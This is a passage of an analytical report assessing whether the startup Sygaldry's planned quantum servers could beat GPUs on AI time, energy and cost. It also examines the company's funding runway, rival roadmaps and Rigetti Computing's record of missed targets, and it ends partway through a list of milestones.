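Using one type of qubit avoids converting between frequencies and leaves only one kind of hardware to perfect. Better codes also help single-type machines. In 2019, Google researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits. A recent single-type design would need about 100,000, fewer than Q-CTRL's mixed machine. Mundada and colleagues object that this design assumes connections between distant qubits that many devices lack. Their own estimate falls to 190,000 with dense memory codes, which also need such connections.

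Machines built from one type of qubit may also need links once they outgrow a single refrigerator or vacuum chamber, but processors of the same type are easier to connect. Superconducting processors, for example, can exchange microwave photons through a cold tube without converting them to light, and researchers have connected refrigerators up to tens of metres apart this way.

Google is developing two types of qubit. In March 2026 it added a neutral-atom programme to its long-running superconducting one and hired the physicist Adam Kaufman to lead the experiments in Boulder, Colorado. According to Neven, superconducting machines have run millions of cycles and now need tens of thousands of qubits, while atom arrays already have many qubits but still need to show that they can run long computations. He wrote of offering platforms suited to different problems and did not announce a machine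 that joins them. Google can therefore benefit from either type without first working out how to link them. That is a sensible hedge while, as Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) puts it, no one yet knows which technology will power future quantum computers.

### Clues to Sygaldry's own hardware

Sygaldry hasn't said which qubits it will combine, and its recent job advertisements narrow the choice only slightly. On 11 November 2026 the company advertised for someone to lead a team working on the theory of qubit devices and of atomic, molecular and optical physics (Quantum Careers' *Senior Manager, Device and AMO Theory*). The manager will set the limits on gate errors and turn the goals for the whole machine into specifications for each device. Experience of modelling several kinds of qubit is an advantage.

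Quantum Careers' 2 December advertisement, *Quantum Hardware Summer 2027 Internship Program*, invites students to help Sygaldry build "multimodality quantum computers". Interns may set up and test experimental hardware or design optical, mechanical and electronic parts. Sygaldry would like applicants to have experience with optics, electronics, and cryogenic or vacuum systems.

This is consistent with a combination of atoms and superconducting circuits but does not prove it, because some ion traps and photon detectors also need cooling, and superconducting refrigerators also use vacuum chambers. Sygaldry could also combine qubit types that already work with light, such as atoms and photons. That would avoid microwave conversion but give up the fast superconducting processor behind the largest speedups in the published models. Outsiders could judge the design much better if Sygaldry published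 the rate and fidelity of entanglement between two of its qubit types, and the error rate of a logical qubit before and after a transfer.

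## Comparing the server with GPUs on time, energy and cost

Even if Sygaldry solves the problems of error correction and links and delivers a working server, a data-centre operator could still buy more GPUs instead to get more AI computing. The server therefore has to beat GPUs on time, energy or cost.

A fair test gives both machines the same task and requires the same quality of output. If the quantum method returns one approximate sample, the GPU also needs to return only one. The GPU runs the best known classical method, not a simulation of the quantum one. The quantum machine's time includes loading data, correcting errors and repeating failed runs. Its energy use includes refrigerators or lasers, control electronics and the classical decoders. Nobody can run this test yet because no fault-tolerant quantum machine is large enough, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what Sygaldry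 would have to achieve.

### Time

Take a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a quantum computer that needs 10 microseconds for each logical step, meaning one operation on error-corrected qubits. The GPU performs 10 billion operations during one quantum step. If a task takes N classical operations and the quantum method offers a quadratic speedup, the two machines tie when

N / 10¹⁵ = √N × 10⁻⁵

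The two machines take the same time when N = 10²⁰, at 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The GPU is faster on any shorter job. If the quantum method needs only (log₂ N)³ steps, the two machines take the same time on a job of about 1.3 seconds.

These rates are round numbers, but they are close to published figures. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) lists a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for Nvidia's H100 GPU, which real programs rarely reach. It also estimates that a Toffoli gate, a three-qubit gate common in quantum arithmetic, takes 5.5 rounds of error checking for each unit of code distance. At distance 20, with superconducting qubits and one microsecond per round, the gate takes 110 microseconds.

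| Assumptions | Classical operations per second | Time per quantum step | Tie with quadratic speedup | Tie with (log₂ N)³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10¹⁵ | 10 µs | 28 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| Faster quantum steps | 10¹⁵ | 1 µs | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Slower quantum steps | 10¹⁵ | 1 ms | 32 years | 3 minutes |
| H100 against Toffoli gates | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 110 µs | 280 days | 18 seconds |
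| 1,000 GPUs | 10¹⁸ | 10 µs | 3.2 years | 2.3 seconds |

With a quadratic speedup, the break-even time grows with the square of the quantum step time, so small hardware differences matter a lot, though they hardly matter with the larger speedup. The last row assumes that the task divides evenly among 1,000 GPUs, as searching and sampling usually do. Quantum search divides less well, so 1,000 quantum computers sharing one search would be only about 32 times faster than one.

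A step in a real algorithm also usually takes more than one gate. Suppose each step contains a calculation that takes the GPU 1,000 operations and the quantum computer 1,000 logical steps in sequence. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would then catch up with the GPU after 3.2 years instead of 28 hours. Sygaldry's method for finding rare events has this structure because each use of its preparation circuit runs a neural network many times. Running parts of the calculation in parallel would let the quantum computer catch up sooner.

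None of these figures includes loading, and a quantum computer that had to load N numbers one by one could never catch up.

### Energy per result

Suppose the quantum machine draws 100 kilowatts and the GPU 1 kilowatt, both including cooling. To use no more energy than the GPU, the quantum machine must finish at least 100 times sooner. In the starting example, it performs one logical step per joule while the GPU performs a trillion operations per joule, so each quantum step must replace at least a trillion classical operations on average.

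With a quadratic speedup, the quantum server and the GPU use the same energy at N = 10²⁴, about 278 megawatt-hours each. The quantum run lasts about 116 days, while the GPU would need 32 years. If the quantum algorithm takes (log₂ N)³ steps instead, their energy use is equal when the quantum run lasts 1.9 seconds and the GPU run about three minutes.

Adding GPUs shortens the 32 years without changing the energy use much. A group of 1,000 GPUs would draw 1,000 times the power for a thousandth of the time, finishing in under 12 days. For the same electricity bill, an operator would get the answer ten times sooner from the GPUs than from the server.

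The 100-kilowatt figure is plausible for a small fault-tolerant machine. *A Carbon-Aware Quantum Computing Framework for LCA-Driven Sustainability in Quantum Cloud Services* (2026) estimates that a machine with 100 logical qubits would draw 112.6 kilowatts, based on scaling up a demonstrated error-correction experiment. Compressors for the refrigerators account for 64 kilowatts and error-correction electronics for 43. The estimate assumes only seven physical qubits per logical qubit. Under assumptions closer to the surface code, the study multiplies the original equipment by 2,500 instead of 175. If the electronics' power rose in proportion, they alone would draw about 600 kilowatts. Sygaldry's sampling method would also need far more than 100 logical qubits, about 15,000 for a small colour photograph.

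Estimates for larger machines vary widely. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) puts a superconducting machine with a million physical qubits at tens to hundreds of kilowatts. The machine draws most of this power continuously, whatever job it is running, so a server that is idle half the time uses nearly twice as much energy per result. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) models qubits made from the spins of electrons in a semiconductor. It finds that a million of them could run on well under a megawatt if some of the control electronics are inside the refrigerator. In the model, those electronics reduce the energy needed by a factor of about 100.

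*The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from RAND, a US research institute, which extrapolated from existing refrigerators to about 6.25 watts per physical qubit. At that rate, a machine that breaks one 2,048-bit encryption key would draw about 125 megawatts, which implies 20 million qubits, and would use 890 megawatt-hours. In the starting example, a machine that drew 125 megawatts would have to run for about 400 years to match the GPU on energy, given a quadratic speedup.

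Reducing the number of qubits saves less energy if the computation then takes longer. Q-CTRL's mixed design for the same factoring problem needs 381,000 qubits but runs for 9.2 days. At 6.25 watts per qubit, it would use about 530 megawatt-hours, or 59 per cent of the energy of the larger design, with 2 per cent of the qubits. Atoms may need less power than superconducting qubits, which would reduce this energy use.

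In some more encouraging models, a quantum computer saves energy before it saves time. *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) finds this for a type of superconducting qubit that naturally suppresses one kind of error, even with realistic cooling and control. According to the spin-qubit study, this is because a quantum gate takes more energy and time than a classical operation, but the gap in energy is much smaller.

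This differs from the example above, where the energy tie came later than the time tie, because both studies compare the quantum machine with leading classical computers, which can draw many megawatts. With the example's figures, 1,000 GPUs draw a megawatt, ten times as much as the quantum machine, which ties with them on energy at 10²⁴ operations and on time only at 10²⁶. Both studies also use the quantum Fourier transform, which leaves its results in amplitudes, whereas the classical version returns every number.

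All these figures come from models or extrapolations. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* points out that no hardware paper reports how much extra power a machine needs to make its logical errors ten times rarer. That would be a very useful measurement to ask Sygaldry for.

### Cost per result

The cost comparison works the same way, with dollars per hour in place of kilowatts. Gundlach and colleagues found cloud prices of $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit IBM processor and $1.30 a second for one from Rigetti Computing. An H100 rented for $2 to $4 an hour. The IBM price comes to $5,760 an hour, about 1,900 times the price of a GPU rented at $3 an hour. If the machine in the starting example cost that much, a quadratic speedup would have to run for about six years, at a cost of over $300 million, before the quantum and GPU costs were equal. With (log₂ N)³ steps, they would be equal after 2.4 seconds,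 at less than $4.

Those prices are for small, noisy processors, so they are a poor guide to the price of a Sygaldry server, which the company hasn't published. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) reports that McKinsey, a consultancy, assumes AI chips are replaced after four years. Purely as an illustration, if a server cost $20 million, lasted that long and ran constantly, its hardware would cost about $570 an hour. Electricity for 100 kilowatts would add $10 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With a quadratic speedup, a job would then have to run for about 220 days for the server to tie with GPUs on cost.

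Electricity is less than 2 per cent of the quantum server's hourly cost in this example, and about 3 per cent of the GPU's rental price. The quantum server could therefore use far less energy per result than the GPU and still be a bad purchase.

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) proposes a general test based on cost. A quantum computer has a "quantum economic advantage" if it solves a problem faster than a comparably expensive classical computer. This test is easier to pass than the usual one, which requires beating the world's best supercomputer. The quantum computer must have enough qubits to run the problem, and the problem must be large enough for the better algorithm to make up for the slower hardware. In MIT Sloan's *What is a quantum economic advantage?*, Thompson compares the algorithm to the route taken in a race, and says that planning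 a better route may not be worth the effort if the race is short.

Choi and colleagues estimated that a classical computer performs about a million operations in the time of one effective quantum operation. They multiplied a factor of 10,000 for raw speed by 100 for error correction. They then calculated the smallest problem on which a quantum computer would outperform a classical one, and repeated the calculation for speed ratios of 10,000 and 100 million.

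| Classical steps | Quantum steps | Ratio of 10⁴ | Ratio of 10⁶ | Ratio of 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in n | n³ | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| n³ | n | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| n² | n | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| n | √n | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |

The paper defines exponential time as 2ⁿ, but the first row matches eⁿ. With 2ⁿ the sizes would be 28, 36 and 43, and exponential speedups would still give an advantage at small problem sizes.

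Their example for the last row is searching DNA for a particular sequence. A human genome has a few billion letters, so reaching 10¹² letters would mean searching hundreds of genomes. Reading in the DNA takes as long as searching it classically, which cancels the speedup unless the user runs many searches on the same data. The search needs 40 logical qubits, which seemed close in 2023, when Choi and colleagues extrapolated from IBM's plans to 40,000 physical qubits in 2026 or 2027. Those dates now look too early, since the largest atom arrays have only about 10,000 atoms.

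### Forecasts for deep learning

The million-to-one ratio compares a quantum computer with an ordinary processor. Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, used an H100 GPU instead of the ordinary processor. A dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations on rented H100s and, they estimate, about 10⁵ logical operations on a quantum computer, a ratio of 10¹³. The 1,000-GPU case in the first table has the same ratio.

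This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It favors the quantum machine by counting each of the 27 qubits in IBM's processor as a logical qubit, although 27 physical qubits are too few for even one surface-code logical qubit that can correct two errors. But rental prices for scarce experimental machines probably overstate what mass-produced ones would cost.

Their forecast adds two limits to the break-even calculation. Past trends in qubit numbers and error rates determine how many logical qubits will be available each year, and no quantum calculation may take longer than a month. In their model, better qubits allow a smaller code, which leaves room for more logical qubits and makes each gate faster. Reducing the physical qubits per logical qubit by a factor of four therefore increases total operations per second eightfold.

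The table gives their results for four tasks. The break-even sizes for matrices and clustering follow from today's ratio of 10¹³.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the best training settings | N | √N | About 10²⁴ candidates | Several hundred in the largest search they knew of |
| Choosing actions in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | N | √N | More than 10²⁰ actions | Far fewer |
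| Multiplying dense square matrices | N³ | N² | About 10¹³ rows | About 16,000 in Llama 3 405B |
| Clustering data | N | log N | About 5 × 10¹⁴ points | About 10¹³ tokens in a large training set |

Matrix multiplication matters most because it takes up most of the running time of today's models. In almost every version of the forecast, the quantum method gains no advantage before 2050. A rough calculation from the forecast's figures suggests that this is because quantum computing at $1 a second would take a month to multiply two matrices with about 500,000 rows each, while GPUs at the same $1 a second would take about an eighth of a second.

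Searching for training settings looks no better. A sixfold improvement in quantum speed per dollar would shorten the break-even search to a month, but that search would still involve more than 10²⁴ candidates. Gundlach and colleagues also count testing a candidate as a single step, when each test requires training a network, so the method is even less practical than their calculation implies.

Clustering is the most promising case. Datasets are growing, and developers already use clustering to remove duplicates and choose training examples. But the quantum method needs QRAM and data that fall into clear clusters. Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of proposals for exponentially faster training, though they accept that such methods could replace some current training if QRAM existed and all the conditions held.

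They also varied their assumptions. Multiplying the constants in the algorithms by anything from a thousandth to 10,000 left matrix multiplication out of reach before 2050 in almost every case. Faster gates could change that, but only if gate speeds improved faster than classical chips have historically. The growth in physical qubits had little effect because time was the main limit. This weakens the case for the separate atomic memory in Sygaldry's plan, since its main attraction is that it saves qubits, and a fast factory for magic states would help more.

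The forecast extrapolates only from superconducting machines, and the researchers released their code but not all of their data on qubit trends. They considered trapped ions too slow and expensive, but found neutral atoms promising, at about $0.10 a second. They also concede that GPU progress may stall in the 2030s and that working fault-tolerant machines could lead to better algorithms. For quadratic speedups, however, the quantum machine falls so far short that correcting any one of these assumptions is unlikely to make it competitive with GPUs.

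### Saving energy with smaller models

A quantum computer might save energy without taking over the main computation. In *Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms*, Flöther, Mikolon and Longobardi (2025) looked for opportunities at each stage of a language model's life and roughly rated each idea. Two of them work at QuantumBasel, a Swiss quantum computing centre.

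| Stage | Possible quantum contribution | Time scale | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Finding clusters and duplicates | Medium term | Low |
| Preprocessing | Compact data loading, including QRAM | Long term | Low |
| Designing the model | Searching for training settings; hybrid layers | Medium term | High |
| Main training | Quantum gradient and optimization methods | Medium term | Medium |
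| Fine-tuning and distillation | Simplifying matrices; reinforcement learning | Near term | High |
| Inference | Choosing which parts of a model to remove | Near term | Medium |
| Monitoring | Detecting unusual data | Medium term | Medium |

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. Several of the ideas would use a quantum computer once to make a model smaller, then run the smaller model many times on GPUs. Fine-tuning is attractive because it sometimes needs only 10 to 100 examples, which a quantum computer could load quickly.

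A quantum run that uses a lot of energy could still be worthwhile if its result is used many times. Flöther and colleagues cite a figure of more than 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. If a 278-megawatt-hour quantum run produced a model that used 10 per cent less energy, the savings would match the energy used by the run after about 84 million such prompts. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. But the quantum run would have to beat the best classical way of shrinking the model, and engineers already shrink models cheaply on GPUs.

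The evidence for such a gain is thin. Flöther and colleagues list early tests, including a clustering of German electricity-grid data and an IonQ system intended to improve the predictions of a fine-tuned language model, but they give no measured energy per result for any of them. Their main comparison is between the tens of kilowatts that a quantum computer may need and the megawatts that a supercomputer uses. This compares power, not energy, and the two machines cannot do the same work. They acknowledge that most machine-learning tasks won't benefit dramatically in the short term, and that core training methods already run very efficiently on classical chips.

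Both papers discuss the proposal to find a network's weights by quantum search. Gundlach and colleagues think this might work for networks whose weights can only be 0 or 1, because the number of combinations is so large. But the useful range is narrow. Eighty such weights have about 10²⁴ combinations, roughly the break-even size, and every two extra weights double the quantum running time. At 200 weights, the search would take about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any machine.

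### The $5.2 trillion and the 125 gigawatts

In its press release, published by The Quantum Insider, Sygaldry says that meeting global demand for AI will take an estimated $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, "including approximately 125 GW of new power generation capacity". Sygaldry gives no source, but both numbers appear in McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025).

The release misdescribes the second number, 125 gigawatts. McKinsey expects companies to add that much AI data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, bringing the total to 156 gigawatts. The figure measures how much power the new centres could use, not how many power stations the world must build. About $1.3 trillion of the $5.2 trillion would go to electricity supply, cooling and electrical equipment, and $3.1 trillion to chips and other computing hardware.

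The numbers also come from the middle of three scenarios. In the lowest, companies add 78 gigawatts and spend $3.7 trillion, and in the highest, they add 205 gigawatts and spend $7.9 trillion. McKinsey warned that it could not yet quantify some important uncertainties, including how much value businesses would get from AI.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, published a newer projection in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Under governments' stated policies, data centres of all kinds would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that AI is the main reason for the increase.

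Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing 114 gigawatts on average. McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will have a capacity of 219 gigawatts by 2030. The two projections are compatible if data centres use about half their capacity on average. They may also differ because McKinsey starts from demand, while the IEA takes account of shortages. The IEA kept its outlook close to the previous year's because of delays in obtaining gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and advanced chips, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Both projections support Sygaldry's point that AI will need much more electricity.

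### The investors' argument about performance per watt

Carmichael Roberts of Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which led the Series A, argues in the release that AI "needs a breakthrough in performance per watt". He told Garfinkle that large language models are becoming more energy-intensive at an "unsustainable" rate.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Demand is rising because more people use AI and because newer applications, such as agents, do far more computing for each request. But energy intensity usually means energy per unit of work, and Modern Power Systems reports the IEA's finding that each AI task is becoming more efficient. Roberts's claim is therefore wrong for a fixed task, though it may be right for the average request.

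Greater efficiency may not reduce data centres' total electricity use. McKinsey cites DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cost about 18 times less to train and about 36 times less for inference than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but expects more experiments and more training to offset such gains. An efficient Sygaldry server could likewise give users more AI for the same electricity without reducing how much data centres consume.

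That would still be valuable to an operator who cannot get more power. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) identifies power grids, not chips, as the main bottleneck. A company waiting years for a grid connection might pay a high price for a machine that produces more results from its existing supply, even if electricity is cheap. This is the best version of the investors' argument, but it depends on energy per result, and Sygaldry has published no estimate of that for any AI task.

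GPUs and classical software will also improve while Sygaldry builds its machine. If GPUs doubled their operations per joule every two years, they would be four times as efficient after four years. In the energy example, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would then need a run of about 460 days to tie, up from 116. If better software also cut the classical method's energy use by a factor of 18, the run would take about 23 years. If the quantum algorithm took (log₂ N)³ steps instead, the run would grow from 1.9 seconds to only 2.1 with the GPU improvement alone, and to about 2.6 with both improvements.

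## Funding, schedule and signs of progress

Sygaldry has announced no customers, so its investors' money has to last until it can sell a server. The $139 million could last until 2030, but only if the company stays small. Its goal of having commercial machines "around the end of the decade" is ambitious, because several larger and better-equipped companies expect only their first fault-tolerant computers by then.

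### How long $139 million would last

According to Purpose Jobs, Sygaldry is spending the money on its quantum and AI teams in Ann Arbor and San Francisco, and is hiring in quantum engineering, AI research, product development and sales. Its investor QDNL Participations says the money is also going toward a first server prototype. Sygaldry has not published a budget, so outsiders can only estimate how fast it is spending.

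The table shows how many years $139 million would last at different levels of spending. It assumes that Sygaldry had the whole sum in April 2026, earns nothing, and spends $300,000 a year per employee, including benefits and office space. Equipment costs include refrigerators, lasers, chip-making and computing time. These figures are illustrative except the smallest team size, which matches the 30 employees that Built In lists.

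| Employees | $5 million a year on equipment | $20 million a year | $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.9 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 75 | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 150 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

To make its money last until the end of 2030, Sygaldry would have to keep its spending to about $30 million a year. At that rate, a team of 30 would leave about $20 million a year for equipment, and a team of 75 would leave about $7 million. If the team averaged 50 people in the first year, 90 in the second and 130 in the third, and the company spent $20 million a year on equipment, the money would run out in spring 2029.

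Chad Rigetti's former company, Rigetti Computing, spends much faster. It made an operating loss of $33.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone and spent $25.5 million on research and development, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rigetti Computing Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate of loss, $139 million would last just over a year. Rigetti Computing runs its own chip factory, which Sygaldry may not need, but Sygaldry has to develop at least two kinds of qubit and a link between them.

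Sygaldry will therefore probably have to raise more money before it has a commercial machine. It would presumably have to show new investors some progress first, perhaps as early as 2028.

### Other quantum funding in 2026

In 2026, quantum companies raised money mainly through private rounds, public offerings and government awards. In a private round, a few investors negotiate a price and buy shares. In a public offering, the company sells shares on a stock exchange and must then publish regular accounts. Government awards usually pay for particular work, although some governments also take shares in return.

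| Company | Amount | Type of funding | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum | $1.68 billion | Public offering | Trapped-ion computers |
| Riverlane | $140 million | Private round | Error-correction chips and software |
| Sygaldry | $139 million | Two private rounds, one of them in 2025 | Planned AI servers |
| Quandela | €130 million | Private round | Photonic computers |
| Universal Quantum | Over $100 million | Private round | Trapped-ion computers |
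| Quantinuum | $100 million | US government award | Trapped-ion computers |
| Rigetti Computing | Up to $100 million | US government award, in return for shares | Superconducting computers |

Sygaldry's total is close to Riverlane's and Quandela's, but those companies are much further along. Riverlane was founded in 2016 and works with several competing computer makers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD back UK quantum startup Riverlane’s $140M round*). Its investors valued it at more than $1.2 billion, about three times Forge's estimate for Sygaldry. Quandela has delivered five quantum computers and earned tens of millions of euros from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French quantum startup Quandela raises €130M for fault-tolerant roadmap*).

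Riverlane also has a narrower task, since it supplies the error-correction layer and leaves the qubits to its customers. Sygaldry plans to build the qubits, the link, the error correction and the AI software with a similar amount of money.

Quantinuum is much larger, with about 800 employees. At the $300,000 per person assumed above, $139 million would pay its staff for only seven months. In June 2026 it sold 28 million shares at $60 each (Quantinuum, 2026), above the $53 to $55 range it had proposed a week earlier. The shares ended their first day 0.3 per cent above the opening price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Quantum computer maker Quantinuum closes flat after $1.68B IPO* (2026).

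Market conditions have since worsened for quantum companies going public. *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* (Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu, 2026) compares eleven listed quantum companies worth more than $500 million each. Six of them began trading in 2026, and by 16 October all six were worth less than at the end of their first day. Quantinuum's market value was then $9.62 billion, down from the $15.6 billion at its offering price reported in LeoDex's *Quantinuum prices IPO at $60 per share, raising $1.68 billion*. If prices stay low, Sygaldry will find it harder to raise a large sum by listing its shares.

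Sygaldry's server might have to work alongside GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which are investing in other quantum companies. Both joined Riverlane's funding round, and AMD plans to invest in the photonic-computer company PsiQuantum (Popa, 2026, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*). Quandela is working with Nvidia to connect quantum processors to AI systems. Sygaldry needs the same kind of connection and may have to rely on chipmakers that have a stake in its competitors.

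Many quantum companies don't survive long enough to finish their plans. Of the 275 that Seskir and colleagues found from 2015 to 2019, 65 had closed or may have become inactive by autumn 2026. Fifteen companies in their wider register had left the quantum business, including Qubrid, which once advertised quantum-computing services and now emphasises GPU infrastructure and AI models. Others find buyers, such as Classiq, a quantum software company that Intel agreed in October to buy for about $1.9 billion.

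### The end of the decade

Leading companies aim to have fault-tolerant machines as early as 2028 or 2029, according to Stanciuc. The table compares some of their published targets with what they have built. IBM's dates come from its 2025 roadmap, Quantinuum's from its 2024 roadmap, and Google's from a goal it announced in 2021.

| Company | Main targets | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates in 2029; 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates in 2033 | 1,121 physical qubits in 2023; a chip testing parts for its error-correction design in 2025 |
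| Google | A useful error-corrected computer by 2029 | A logical qubit that became more reliable as its code grew, in 2024 |
| Quantinuum | 192 physical qubits in 2027; a fully fault-tolerant machine in 2029 | The 98-qubit Helios, on sale since November 2025 |
| Quandela | Error-corrected prototypes by 2028; fault tolerance by 2029 | Five machines delivered |

These companies have met some of their targets. Quantinuum launched Helios in 2025, as promised, and IBM released its 1,121-qubit chip in the year it had planned. But in 2022 IBM also promised a machine with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, then shifted its plans to smaller chips with fewer errors. IBM, Rigetti Computing and the Finnish company IQM are now aiming for 1,000-qubit systems, according to The Quantum Space's *Quantum Hardware 2026* (2026).

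Google's roadmap has six milestones and ends with a million physical qubits. The third milestone is a logical qubit that fails about once in a million steps, while Google's 2024 logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds of error checking. Google would have to reduce that error rate more than a thousandfold to reach the third milestone, and then scale up to a million physical qubits.

Even if every company keeps to its schedule, a fault-tolerant machine in 2029 may be too small to help with AI. In Sygaldry's published sampling method, an event with a probability of one in a million requires chaining together about 1,170 preparations of the quantum state, even with the most efficient form of amplitude amplification. At the 1,280 neural-network runs per preparation calculated earlier, that is about 1.5 million runs. IBM's limit of 100 million gates in 2029 would leave fewer than 70 gates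 for each run, far too few for a useful network.

This method also needs 15,360 logical qubits for a small colour photograph, more than seven times as many as IBM plans for 2033.

Sygaldry may have a better algorithm that it hasn't published. But on a machine like IBM's, it would need much more than a quadratic speedup to beat a GPU. In the earlier example, a quantum computer with 10-microsecond steps and a quadratic speedup matched the GPU only after 10 billion steps, 100 times IBM's limit for 2029. With an algorithm that needed only (log₂ N)³ steps, it matched the GPU after about 130,000, well within that limit.

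Quandela expects large-scale useful systems no earlier than 2032, four years after its first error-corrected prototypes. At that pace, a company would need an error-corrected prototype by the end of 2026 to sell useful machines in 2030. Sygaldry has not announced such a prototype, and in November it was still advertising for a manager to set its gate-error limits and device specifications, according to Quantum Careers.

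The research firm Gartner expects no large business AI workload to run on quantum hardware by 2028 (Davison, 2026, *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon*). Sygaldry could still meet its target if that forecast is right, but it would have only about two years to go from the first such workload to commercial production.

### Rigetti Computing's early targets

Chad Rigetti has set public deadlines before. While he was chief executive of Rigetti Computing, until late 2022, the company announced several targets and told investors about them when it went public.

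| Announced | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 128 qubits within 12 months | Missed; the company had about 30 qubits in 2020 |
| June 2021 | 80 qubits later that year | Limited access in December 2021 and general release in February 2022 |
| October 2021 | 1,000 qubits in 2024 and 4,000 in 2026 | Postponed in May 2022 to 2025 and at least 2027; the company missed the 2025 date too |
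| 2022 | 84 qubits in early 2023 and 336 later in 2023 | The 84-qubit chip was in internal use by March 2023, after he had left; the company postponed the larger one |

Rigetti met or nearly met its nearer targets when it already had most of the technology, as with the 80-qubit machine, which joined two 40-qubit chips. It missed its more ambitious targets by years. Qbitoro's *Rigetti Computing Stock (RGTI)* describes the company's present system as having 108 qubits, still fewer than the 128 promised for 2019. Rigetti now hopes to have more than 300 in mid-2028, over four years after it originally planned to have 336.

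Delays continued after Chad Rigetti left Rigetti Computing. In 2025 its new management promised a machine with more than 100 qubits and a typical two-qubit gate accuracy of 99.5 per cent by the end of that year. The company reached that accuracy in November 2026, about 11 months late. This suggests that the earlier delays came partly from the difficulty of the hardware or the company's approach to it, not only from Chad Rigetti's optimism.

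The record is a good reason to doubt any precise date for a new kind of machine from Sygaldry. It is weak evidence of whether the machine will eventually work, because the two companies have different designs and staff, and quantum hardware has improved greatly since 2018. The same four-year delay would move Sygaldry's first commercial machines to about 2034, but one company's experience with one type of qubit isn't a reliable basis for estimating the delay.

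Chad Rigetti built a company that made its own chips, offered working quantum computers over the internet and attracted enough investment to go public. That experience should help Sygaldry recruit, build prototypes and raise money, but it does not show that he can deliver a machine that speeds up AI.

### A quantum computer in an Oracle data centre

Companies other than Sygaldry may soon operate a quantum computer beside AI hardware in a commercial data centre. In August 2026, Quantinuum (2026) and the cloud company Oracle announced that they would install Helios in one of Oracle's AI data centres in the United States. Customers would use it over the internet, alongside Oracle's GPUs and conventional supercomputers, and pay Oracle for access instead of buying a machine. Oracle said it would preview the service "in the coming months" but reserved the right to change the plan.

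Helios has 98 trapped-ion qubits, and researchers have used it in demonstrations with up to 48 logical qubits. Its two-qubit gates are 99.921 per cent accurate on average, or about one error in every 1,270 gates. Helios can therefore run useful experiments, but not the long computations that Sygaldry's published method requires.

The companies want to explore uses including drug discovery, materials science, financial modelling and AI, but they do not name an AI task that Helios completes faster than a GPU. Installing the two machines in the same building shortens the connection between them but does not change how many steps an algorithm needs or how long each quantum gate takes.

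The energy figures in the announcement do not show an advantage either, because they measure power rather than energy per result. Helios draws about 60 kilowatts, not counting the building's air conditioning, while leading supercomputers draw 16 to 39 megawatts.

The industry could still learn a lot from the installation, because Oracle will be able to measure how often Helios needs repairs, how quickly it exchanges data with GPUs and whether customers keep using it after their first experiments. *Oracle set to bring quantum computing to OCI for hybrid AI workloads* (Swain, 2026) describes Helios as a planned cloud service, and many companies might first use a Sygaldry server through the cloud too.

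Other companies are running similar tests. The Australian start-up Diraq has put a small silicon-based quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney, according to Digital Journal's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026). Quandela already operates machines at a supercomputing centre near Paris and on a French cloud service. Installing a prototype in a data centre would also be engineering progress for Sygaldry, but it would not be evidence of faster AI.

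### Six milestones for Sygaldry

By early December 2026, Sygaldry had published evidence of partial progress on the first of these milestones, but no evidence that it had reached any of the others. The milestones are listed in approximate order, since the company can work on several at once.

1. A named workload. Sygaldry would specify an AI task that customers already pay to run, the size of the problem, the accuracy required and the best classical method. Kodama and colleagues partly did this by choosing rare-event sampling from generative models. But they tested it on simple artificial data that classical methods handle well, so the company still has to identify a commercial case.

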